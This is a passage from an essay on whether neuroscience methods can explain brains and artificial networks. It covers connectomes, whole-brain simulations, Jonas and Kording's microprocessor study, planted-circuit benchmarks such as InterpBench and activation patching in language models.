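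The reasons given for the shortfall are more useful than the number. Electrodes tend to pick up large, active neurons and miss quiet ones, which is an access problem. But experimenters had also relied on simple stimuli, such as bars and gratings, and had mostly tested theories that suited them, and better electrodes would not have fixed either problem.

Prediction has improved a lot since then. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used deep artificial networks to predict about half of the explainable variation (excluding random differences between repeated trials) in monkey V1 responses to natural images. The improvement came from replacing an easily understood model with deep networks that almost nobody can interpret.

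Since 2025, researchers have also had data on both the activity and the wiring of a large piece of mouse visual cortex. The MICrONS project, an American collaboration, recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. It then sliced and reconstructed roughly a cubic millimetre of the same brain, which contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Neurons that responded to similar visual features were more likely to be connected, even after the researchers accounted for how close the neurons' fibres came to each other. A related artificial network, trained on recordings from several mice, predicted responses to kinds of video absent from its training data.

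This largely answers the old complaint about missing data, at least for one small region. It gives a general rule about the wiring and a very good predictor of activity, but it does not explain how the region helps a mouse recognise anything. Many of the fibres also run out of the reconstructed volume, so their sources are unknown.

### Simulating whole brains

The Human Brain Project, which Park offered as a warning, tried to avoid partial explanations by simulating the whole brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with plans to combine data from molecules up to whole brains in supercomputer simulations, to help researchers study disease and design new kinds of computer.

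In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the Human Brain Project's management and narrow aims. Its founder, Henry Markram, lost control of it the following year, and it then shifted towards shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had cost about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases, software and a research platform, but no simulated human brain.

Besides its management problems, the project lacked the data it needed. Nobody had a connectome of a human brain, or of any mammal's, let alone the strength of each synapse. The missing data could by itself explain the project's failure. Even if it had succeeded, researchers would have had a second complicated brain to explain, although one that was much easier to experiment on.

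The fruit fly is a better test because it has a connectome. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Maps that join the brain to the nerve cord, roughly the fly's spinal cord, followed in 2025. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues) presents one of them.

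Two models published with or shortly before the full map used the wiring to predict what neurons do. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole brain, giving every neuron the same simple dynamics and setting connections by synapse count and predicted transmitter. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between mattered, and experiments in real flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuromodulators and the fly's internal state, so it cannot explain why a full fly stops eating.

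Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring and trained the unknown cell and synapse properties so that the network could detect motion. The resulting model agreed well with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. They had not trained it on any recordings of neural activity, so this agreement is stronger evidence than a good fit to such recordings would be. However, they had to know that the circuit detects motion, and they would not know what the circuits in most of the brain do.

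*Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes further predictions from the fly's wiring. Researchers used the wiring to divide a known type of visual neuron, Dm3, into three subtypes arranged along different axes of the eye. They predicted that these subtypes help the fly process shapes, and later recordings supported this. Researchers also inferred from the wiring that two groups of neurons switch each other off, and that aggression affects this switch. An experiment confirmed that aggressive behaviour depended on this switch. These are successes, but Kyllmann and Keesey chose them to show the value of connectomes and do not say how many predictions failed.

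Some researchers have connected simulated brains to simulated bodies, and a few people have called the results "uploads". In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how much realistic behaviour tells us about such models by giving a simulated fly the brain of a worm, an animal without legs. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor neuron output into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically.

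Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because the trained network did all the learning. The realistic walking was therefore no evidence that the brain model was right. More generally, a video of a simulated animal behaving normally is not enough to show that the model of its brain is correct. This does not undermine the work on feeding and motion, where researchers compared individual simulated neurons with real ones.

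Larger simulations have mainly shown that computers can now run them. In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, so the researchers filled in most of the connections statistically. The simulation may eventually help test ideas about disease or brain rhythms, but it does not yet explain any behaviour.

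### The cases that neuroscientists have explained

The action potential, or spike, is probably what the field has explained best. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked it out in 1952 using a squid nerve fibre so thick that they could put electrodes inside it. They held the fibre's voltage at fixed levels and measured the sodium and potassium currents separately. Then they wrote an equation for how the voltage changes when it is free to move:

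C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, V the voltage and I the current put in. Each of the other terms is one kind of current through the membrane, with a maximum conductance g and a voltage E at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the sodium and potassium pathways are open. When the voltage rises, the sodium pathways open quickly, which lets in more positive charge and raises the voltage further. They then close while the slower potassium pathways open, which brings the voltage back down.

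Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted their equations with the voltage held constant. When they let it vary, the equations produced a spike of the right shape and predicted that it would travel at 18.8 metres per second, close to the 21.2 they measured. They did not know what the ion pathways were made of, and biologists identified the protein channels only decades later.

The fly's heading circuit is a success at the level of a whole circuit. Rats have neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular direction, and in the mid-1990s theorists proposed that such cells could work as a ring. Each cell excites cells with similar preferred directions and inhibits those with opposite ones. One simple version is

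τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + [Σ_j (J₁ cos(θ_i − θ_j) − J₀) r_j + b]₊

where r_i is the activity of the cell that prefers direction θ_i, τ sets how fast it responds, J₁ and J₀ set the excitation and inhibition, b is a constant input, and the bracket replaces negative values with zero. With suitable settings, activity settles into a single bump. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring, so its position can store a direction. To update it when the animal turns, the theory adds cells that push the bump one way or the other.

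In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a bump of neural activity in a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it kept tracking the fly's heading in darkness, though less accurately. When researchers later used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, the first one disappeared, as ring attractor theory predicts. Other groups found the cells that push the bump around the ring. Their connections are shifted in the direction they push it, and the connectome confirmed this arrangement. But the wiring alone does not show which visual connections set the bump's position, because plasticity selects which ones are active.

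The circuit that holds the eyes steady solves a related problem. The brain moves the eyes with a brief burst of activity that signals the speed of the movement. The muscles then need a constant signal to keep the eyes from drifting back to the centre. So some circuit has to integrate the speed commands, adding them up and remembering the total. Before anyone knew how such an integrator worked, David Robinson used measurements of eye movements to argue that it existed.

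A single cell forgets its input in a fraction of a second. Feedback can make the memory last much longer:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + v

Here r is the circuit's activity, v the speed command and w the strength of the feedback. When v is zero, the activity decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.995, the memory lasts about 20 seconds. If w falls to 0.99, it lasts only about 10 seconds, and if w rises above 1, the activity grows and the eyes drift outwards. Researchers trained the integrator in goldfish to be leaky or unstable by moving the surroundings in step with the fish's eyes. In 2024, researchers used the wiring of a young zebrafish's brainstem to build a model that reproduced how the fish's neurons represent eye position. Researchers still debate how real circuits keep the feedback so precise, but properties of individual cells probably help.

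In each of these cases, researchers knew what to measure. The system controlled or tracked one quantity (a voltage, a direction or an eye position), and researchers could change it and observe the result. They also had a theory precise enough for experiments to disprove. For the heading circuit, the theory came about 20 years before the decisive recordings, as one would expect if access to the circuit had been the main obstacle.

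The successes are therefore evidence against the idea that every part of a nervous system is intrinsically hard to understand. But they are also the easy cases, because they involve problems that reduce to a few variables. Nobody knows whether recognising a face or understanding a sentence reduces to anything similar.

### What neuroscientists think of their progress

Neuroscientists disagree about whether more data will be enough to explain how brains work. In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, Gomez-Marin (2021) argues that the worm's connectome taught researchers "virtually nothing" about its behaviour, and that large projects lack theory, which he describes as the art of discarding information. His verdict on the worm is too harsh, since the connectome helped to explain how it responds to touch, and he accepts that connectomes help to explain simple motor patterns. His complaint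 about theory is harder to dismiss, because successful explanations have left out detail. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, explained the action potential without knowing what the channels were made of.

Kyllmann and Keesey are more hopeful. They regard a connectome as necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to a reference genome, which many kinds of research can draw on. They also note that reverse engineering a microprocessor would be impossible without its wiring diagram. In 2015, Emmons thought new tools had made it possible to work towards fully reverse engineering the worm's nervous system, but nobody has yet done so.

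The neuroscientist Mark Humphries doubts that the brain can be completely understood. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, he says this would require that there is a finite amount to know, that we can physically get at it, and that we can understand it once we have it. If these conditions were independent and each had a probability of 0.79, the probability of all three holding would be less than one half. He suspects that the light needed to record and stimulate a large share of a human brain's neurons at once would scatter too much and heat the tissue, changing the activity researchers wanted to observe.

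Humphries sets a very high standard. The first condition could fail for any science, since each good explanation raises new questions, yet scientists have still explained the action potential. The second is about access, and depends on the physics of living tissue. For the third, he draws on philosophers who doubt that people can understand consciousness, which is a different problem from finding out how a circuit works. He also thinks neuroscientists may one day reach a more modest goal, predicting the link between brain activity and behaviour well enough to repair any malfunction without ever completely understanding the brain.

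## Testing the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor

Even if neuroscientists could record every neuron in a brain, they would still need methods that turn the recordings into an explanation. They can test such a method by trying it on something that people already understand. Yuri Lazebnik suggested this to his fellow biologists in 2002. He studied how cells kill themselves. His colleagues were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, and he had the impression that the more facts they learned, the less they understood.

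### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that it is a box that should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which he names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that the radio can play without the rod but needs a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two components the radio needs.

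Anyone who knows radios will guess that the rod and the graphite object are aerials for different wavebands. Everything the biologists found is correct, but they still cannot explain how the radio turns radio waves into sound.

Lazebnik's test of understanding is whether biologists can repair a broken radio. They can if a part has burnt out, because it will be black and smell of burning. They probably can't if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because the problem doesn't show in how the parts look or connect. A trained repairman could fix either fault. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits in standard symbols and mark the key quantities, so they can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen and calculate what it should do. He complained that biologists put a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and draw arrows from it to everything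 else.

He expected colleagues to reply that cells are too complicated for an engineer's approach. He answered that a method that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one. But the radio was only a thought experiment, and the repairman in it had an advantage that no biologist has, because radio designers wrote down how radios work.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, formalised Lazebnik's criterion mathematically. Under their definition, someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system must be able to produce a short computer program that takes a desired change in the system's behaviour and finds a minimal set of interventions that would cause it. The limit on length prevents the program from storing a copy of the whole system.

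Gurushankar and Grover then proved, under certain assumptions, that no procedure can meet this standard for every system, even given a full description of each system's parts and connections. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, a computer science result about what no program can determine for all programs. The proof doesn't rule out success on particular systems, and they solved several small examples, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

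### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording ran the kind of test on an early computer chip that Lazebnik had only imagined running on a radio. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem that led them to it. Neuroscientists lacked the data to test their methods of analysis, and without tested methods they could not tell whether the data would be useful.

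The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the wiring, partly with software and partly by hand. They identified 3,510 transistors that act as switches. Their map was accurate enough for an exact simulation, which gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. This comes to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. In the simulation, researchers can repeat a run perfectly or disable any transistor.

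The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick hardware.

Most computer science students learn how a chip like this works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the sums, using one-bit adders. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

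### Seven methods and what they found

Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections. The types matched real differences in role. One contained transistors that hold a stored digit, two contained mostly inverters (which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and another controlled when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. In a brain, researchers would probably call these cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The sorting also doesn't show what the chip does with the numbers in its registers.

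In the lesion experiment, they forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of lesioning one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three games still started | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game failed | 186 | 5% |
| Two games failed | 200 | 6% |
| All three games failed | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them is presumably off by one.)

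The chip has no parts for particular games, so no engineer would describe the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors, Space Invaders transistors and Pitfall transistors. Each transistor helps carry out some simple general function, such as addition. A lesion can stop one game and spare the other two just because that game, before its first frame appears, uses the function in a way the others don't. The same lesion might also stop a fourth game that needs the function.

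The scoring was also crude, since a lesion that let a game start but ruined it a minute later counted as harmless. Single lesions cannot reveal parts that can substitute for each other, and testing every pair would take more than six million lesions.

Next, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as neurons in visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Yet none of the five transistors they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording think these responses probably reflect different stages of the game. If a game first shows a dark screen and later draws bright figures, any transistor that switches on more often in the second stage will seem to respond to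 bright pixels.

They also looked at how often transistors in a group of 64 switched on together. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, which suggests treating the transistors as independent. But a model that did so was badly wrong about how often many of them switched on at once. Weak correlations add up in a large group. If n units each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total activity is

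nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 64 units and a pairwise correlation of 0.05 (a number invented for illustration), the variance of the units' summed activity is about four times what it would be if they were independent. Neurons also combine weak pairwise correlations with strong collective ones, and neuroscientists often hope to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact very simply but produce remarkably similar statistics, so we can learn little from these statistics about the kind of interaction that produced them.

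To imitate recordings from whole brain regions, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over patches of the chip. The averages looked quite like real brain signals. Different patches had different rhythms, and the power at each frequency roughly followed a power law, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system is at a critical point between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

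They then used these regional signals to ask which parts of the chip influence which others. The method, Granger causality, compares two ways of predicting a signal Y. One uses only Y's own past, and the other also uses the past of a second signal X:

Y(t) = Σ_k a_k Y(t − k) + Σ_k b_k X(t − k) + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if including X makes predictions of Y more accurate. Despite the name, this doesn't show that X affects Y. If two regions both follow a third signal, one slightly later than the other, the earlier one can Granger-cause the later one without either affecting the other.

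On the chip, the method was partly right. It correctly showed that the instruction decoders affect the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its sums. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording could tell which findings were true only because they knew the chip's design. A neuroscientist with a similar diagram of a brain would need another way to check each arrow.

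The last method used all 3,510 transistors together. It approximates the table of activity X by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, choosing W and H to minimise

‖WH − X‖²

One of the smaller tables contains a few patterns of activity across the transistors, and the other gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely tracked the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it.

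These findings are correct and probably the best result in the study. Neuroscientists who find such a match usually take it to mean that the brain uses the variable. The chip certainly uses its clock, but the clock paces everything the chip does, and any program reads and writes memory. Neither signal therefore helps explain how the chip adds two numbers or follows an instruction.

### Is the chip a fair test?

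Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop before publication, some people said they had once had the same idea, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the study expressed something that most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said aloud.

Terrence Sejnowski, another neuroscientist, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, and when one circuit fails, others can often take over. Brains also change their wiring as they learn. They evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications.

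Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ, but many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is small and deterministic and its transistors are all alike. Redundancy is a weak defence of lesion studies, because if a brain can work around damage, a neuroscientist who sees no effect has even less reason to conclude that the damaged part does nothing.

Still, a method can suit a complicated system better than a simple one. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers deliberately isolate the layers of a computer from one another, so people who design transistors and people who write video games hardly need to think about each other's work. Evolution, development and learning don't separate layers this way, and can improve behaviour only by gradually adjusting the parts that produce it. The essay suggests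 that this ties the activity of individual parts more closely to the outside world. This would explain why researchers can find neurons that respond to one celebrity, or erase a particular memory in an animal, but find nothing comparable in a chip.

The same reasoning would apply to artificial networks, because training also adjusts their weights gradually to improve overall performance. The essay presents this explanation as a guess. It also acknowledges that finding such neurons, and even stimulating them to steer behaviour, falls well short of a full mechanistic account.

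Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron while a young zebrafish swam to hold its position against an apparent current. They then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity had tracked the movement. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but destroying an area that researchers thought was important for swimming made the fish swim more often. The lesions changed the fish's behaviour by degrees, whereas the chip either started a game or didn't. Benster thinks this may make lesions more informative in brains, but he doubts that lesions alone would meet Jonas and Kording's standard.

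Sejnowski also objected that many programs can run on one chip, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". A SelfAwarePatterns blog post about Jonas and Kording's study develops this point. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in memory, outside the chip, so damaging a transistor to see what happens to the game is like damaging a person's brain and checking only whether they can still play Donkey Kong. A commenter on the post imagined a computer simulating a neural network that recognises cats. Deleting one unit from the simulated network would be equivalent to killing a neuron. Destroying one of the computer's transistors could affect every unit at once, which is more like removing a gene from every neuron in a brain.

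According to the post, Jonas thinks nobody can be sure that brains lack a software layer. But damage to a particular brain region often removes a particular ability, which the post argues would be surprising if the brain were a general-purpose computer. The objection is even stronger for artificial networks. A network's learned procedure is in its weights, so researchers who ablate a unit change the procedure itself, though this is slightly less clear for language models, whose behavior also depends on the instructions in the prompt. The chip's lesion results are therefore a poor guide to what ablations can reveal about a network.

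However, the objection does not excuse the failure of the other methods. Jonas and Kording hoped to find registers, adders and the way these fit together, all of which are in the chip, rather than the rules of Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording make some of the most serious criticisms themselves. They describe their use of the methods as naive and the methods as "classic". They simulated only the start of each game, which exercises a narrow range of what the chip can do, and no experiment isolated a single operation. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated one piece of arithmetic at every step. Knowing which sum a faulty adder gets wrong helps to locate the broken gate, but watching whether Donkey Kong starts doesn't show which sum was wrong.

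Benster adds that the microprocessor study left out stimulation. He imagines a researcher who controls the voltages on one transistor and measures its output, then does the same with a handful of transistors and recognises a logic gate, then moves up to an adder. This could well work on a chip, but on a brain the researcher would have to know which groups of neurons form a module, and Benster says nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy of modules.

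The Visual6502 team reverse-engineered this chip from photographs, helped by the fact that engineers had built it from familiar components. Jonas and Kording say that better theories would have helped them most, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches.

The chip is therefore not intrinsically hard to understand. Since Jonas and Kording also had perfect recordings, exact lesions and perfect repetition, the failure must come from the methods or from how they used them. This supports the third explanation for slow progress in neuroscience, poor methods or theories, and counts against the hope that better recordings alone would be enough. It gives almost no evidence about whether brains are intrinsically hard to understand.

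It is also only one study by two people, who reported each method's output without using it to design the next experiment. A whole field that followed up its false leads would do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Planting the answer in a neural network

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods but thinks artificial networks are better for this than a chip, because they are more like brains and researchers have complete access to them. Neuroscientists often attribute what they can't explain in a brain to neuromodulators or to a region they didn't record. With an artificial network, they would have to admit that the method had fallen short. In several tests on artificial networks, how selectively a unit responded to particular inputs mattered much less for performance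 than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

Lindsay prefers to test methods on networks that nobody understands yet. Researchers who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and the mechanisms they build into test networks tend to be simple. She would judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the results of new experiments. But a partly wrong explanation can pass every test that anyone thinks of, so interpretability researchers have also built networks with known mechanisms.

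Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and usually an MLP, which processes each token separately. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that converts a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are of a given kind. Because the compiler sets every weight, researchers know which components carry out each step.

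Compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never represent several features in overlapping directions, whereas trained networks seem to. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that success on compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained models.

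Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get round this in *InterpBench* by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit from the language model GPT-2. During training, they run a network on one input but replace one component's activation with its value on another input. If the component carries out a certain step of the program, the network's output should change exactly as the program's would if they swapped the result of that step.

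An earlier version of this training swapped only the components that were supposed to be in the circuit, which left a loophole. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2, and the network's output is the sum of three components:

output = a + u₁ + u₂, where a = 3x + 2, u₁ = x and u₂ = −x

Only a is supposed to affect the output. When x is 1, the output is 5, which is correct. Swapping in the value of a from x = 4 gives 14, which is also correct, because u₁ and u₂ cancel. But swapping in only u₁ from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so u₁ affects the output too. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on inputs held back from training.

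Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods of circuit discovery on these 16 networks. The methods are meant to find the connections (or, in one case, the components) that a network uses for a task. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random connection outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | How it judges what belongs to the circuit | Result |
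| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | Replaces the signal along a connection and measures the effect | Best overall |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect from gradients at several points between two inputs | Not statistically distinguishable from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections the task needs | Worse than ACDC, but a close third |
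| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components the task needs | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect from a gradient at one point | Poor |

A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing on components about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods. But on one of the 16 networks, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

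Plain attribution patching probably did poorly because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. If a component works like a switch that is fully on or off, nudging it slightly does nothing, although flipping it would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Measuring the gradient at several points between one input and the other can detect the flip.

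Some interpretability methods recover planted circuits fairly well, and better than Jonas and Kording's methods recovered the organisation of the chip. But the task is easier, because each network is tiny and does only one thing, and the methods only have to identify which connections matter. A person still has to work out what the circuit computes. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because their networks have too few features for a meaningful result. They see the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails on these networks will not give accurate circuits in a large language model.

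Even the planted answer may not be completely true. When Gupta and colleagues set activations outside the circuit to zero, instead of swapping them or replacing them with an average, some supposedly irrelevant components affected the output. Researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable because it can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. Changing the type of ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents tools for circuit analysis.

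In larger models, nobody has planted the circuit, so researchers often compare a method's results with a circuit that people found by hand. The usual example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "After Anna and Paul had lunch, Paul handed the bill to". *S^3martCirc* (2026) measures what share of this circuit's components different automated methods recover. Its own method does best, and several others recover much less, even when they can select up to 200 components. But the comparison only tests agreement with earlier researchers, who may have missed something. Gupta and colleagues point out that such circuits do not fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

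A method can also find the right circuit and then reject it, if the score it uses to compare candidates is misleading. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 gives the right sum digit for a one-bit adder in three cases out of four. If the test rarely includes 1 + 1, this wrong circuit will score almost as well as the right one, and a small quirk in the score could put it ahead. To test scoring separately from the search for candidates, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) supplies two circuits of the same size, one better than the other, and checks which one each scoring rule ranks higher. Some of its test cases come from InterpBench. It also cites earlier work that found inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model.

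In a naturally trained network, there may not be a single right circuit to recover. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods found different circuits for the same task when researchers varied the inputs, and even when they repeated the search on the same kind of input. The circuits nevertheless carried out the same computation. In all but the smallest models, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of their performance. Similarly, in the crab's stomach, circuits with very different settings produce the same rhythm. Any one of these circuits can show how the network does the task, but removing a dangerous ability by cutting connections may require finding all of them.

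## What is easier to study in an artificial network

People who reject premise 2 because they think neuroscience is limited mainly by access usually point to ways that artificial networks are easier to study. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six, although Olah admits he doesn't know much about neuroscience. Millidge gave a similar list in his 2022 reply to Park.

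Olah made the reverse argument in a keynote to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference, as an attendee recounts in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). He argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't work out language models, they probably can't work out brains either. This inference is safer than the one from brains to networks, because failing at a harder task shows little about whether someone could do an easier one.

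### Recording everything

Neuroscientists record a small sample of a brain's neurons. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* (Ghaderi, Crochet and Petersen, 2026) reports recordings of 10,294 neurons from 14 mice over 35 sessions, using up to five probes at once. That is an average of about 300 neurons per session, out of roughly 70 million in a mouse's brain. The recordings also contain noise, and software has to assign each spike to a cell.

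In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation, without noise, on millions of inputs. If they forget to save something, they can run the network again, and its units will not have changed. Ghaderi and colleagues could not recover missing data this way. They had not filmed their mice while silencing parts of the brain, so when a mouse failed to respond, they could not tell whether it had made the wrong decision or had been unable to move properly.

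Researchers also have the weights, which give the strength and sign of every connection. For the worm, neuroscientists had to estimate both.

Researchers can read all of these numbers without knowing which ones matter. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers. Each layer has 6,400 MLP units and passes on 1,600 numbers, which adds up to 384,000 values across all layers for each token. At two bytes each, the values for a million tokens take up about 770 gigabytes. Researchers can recompute these values instead of storing them, but they still have to decide where to look and work out what the values represent. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of their microprocessor and faced the same problem.

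### Changing one thing at a time

In optogenetics, neuroscientists genetically modify neurons so that light can switch them on or off. In an artificial network, researchers can set any unit to any value, push the activations along any direction, or edit a single weight.

Olah gives three early examples. David Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off units in the network. Jacob Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy without damaging its other skills. Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of a vision network by hand and spliced their version into the original. The third example comes close to the replacement standard of understanding, at least for that part of the network, because writing a working substitute requires a fairly good idea of what the original does.

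Millidge hopes that edits like these will let researchers correct a dangerous behaviour without understanding the whole network. Park replied that the edits would probably have unforeseeable side effects and need a lot of trial and error. Exact control makes the trials easy to run, but doesn't help researchers predict the side effects.

### Moving one fact between two runs

Researchers use activation patching, which combines complete recordings with exact control, to find out which parts of a network carry a particular piece of information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

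The researcher first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations. In this clean run, the model should answer "Paris". She then runs the Colosseum prompt, where the answer should be "Rome". Finally, she runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation, such as the output of one layer's MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, with the saved value from the clean run. The rest of the network then runs as normal with the substituted value.

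To measure the effect, she compares the scores that the model gives to the two answers. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 5 in the Eiffel Tower run, −3 in the Colosseum run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.5, so patching this one activation moved D halfway from its Colosseum value to its Eiffel Tower value. An effect of 0 would mean the patch made no difference, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other place she wants to test.

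The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the comparison excludes whatever the runs share, such as the grammar or the expectation of a place name. Ablation is less specific, because removing a component that handles grammar could also spoil the answer, even if it has nothing to do with landmarks. This is one reason to prefer patching in most situations, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends.

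The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a clean activation into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore "Paris". Copying a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original activation was necessary. If two components both carry the landmark's identity and either one is enough to produce "Paris", the first test will identify both. The second will identify neither, because the other component is still enough when one is replaced. If the model needs both components, the results are reversed.

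*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used an early version of the method to test GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that the model knew. The researchers corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the tokens that named the subject, instead of swapping in another subject, and repeated this with ten samples of noise. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0% on the original prompts. When the researchers ran the corrupted prompts but restored the single most effective activation at the subject's last token, the average probability was 19.5%. That figure is somewhat high because it uses the best layer for each prompt.

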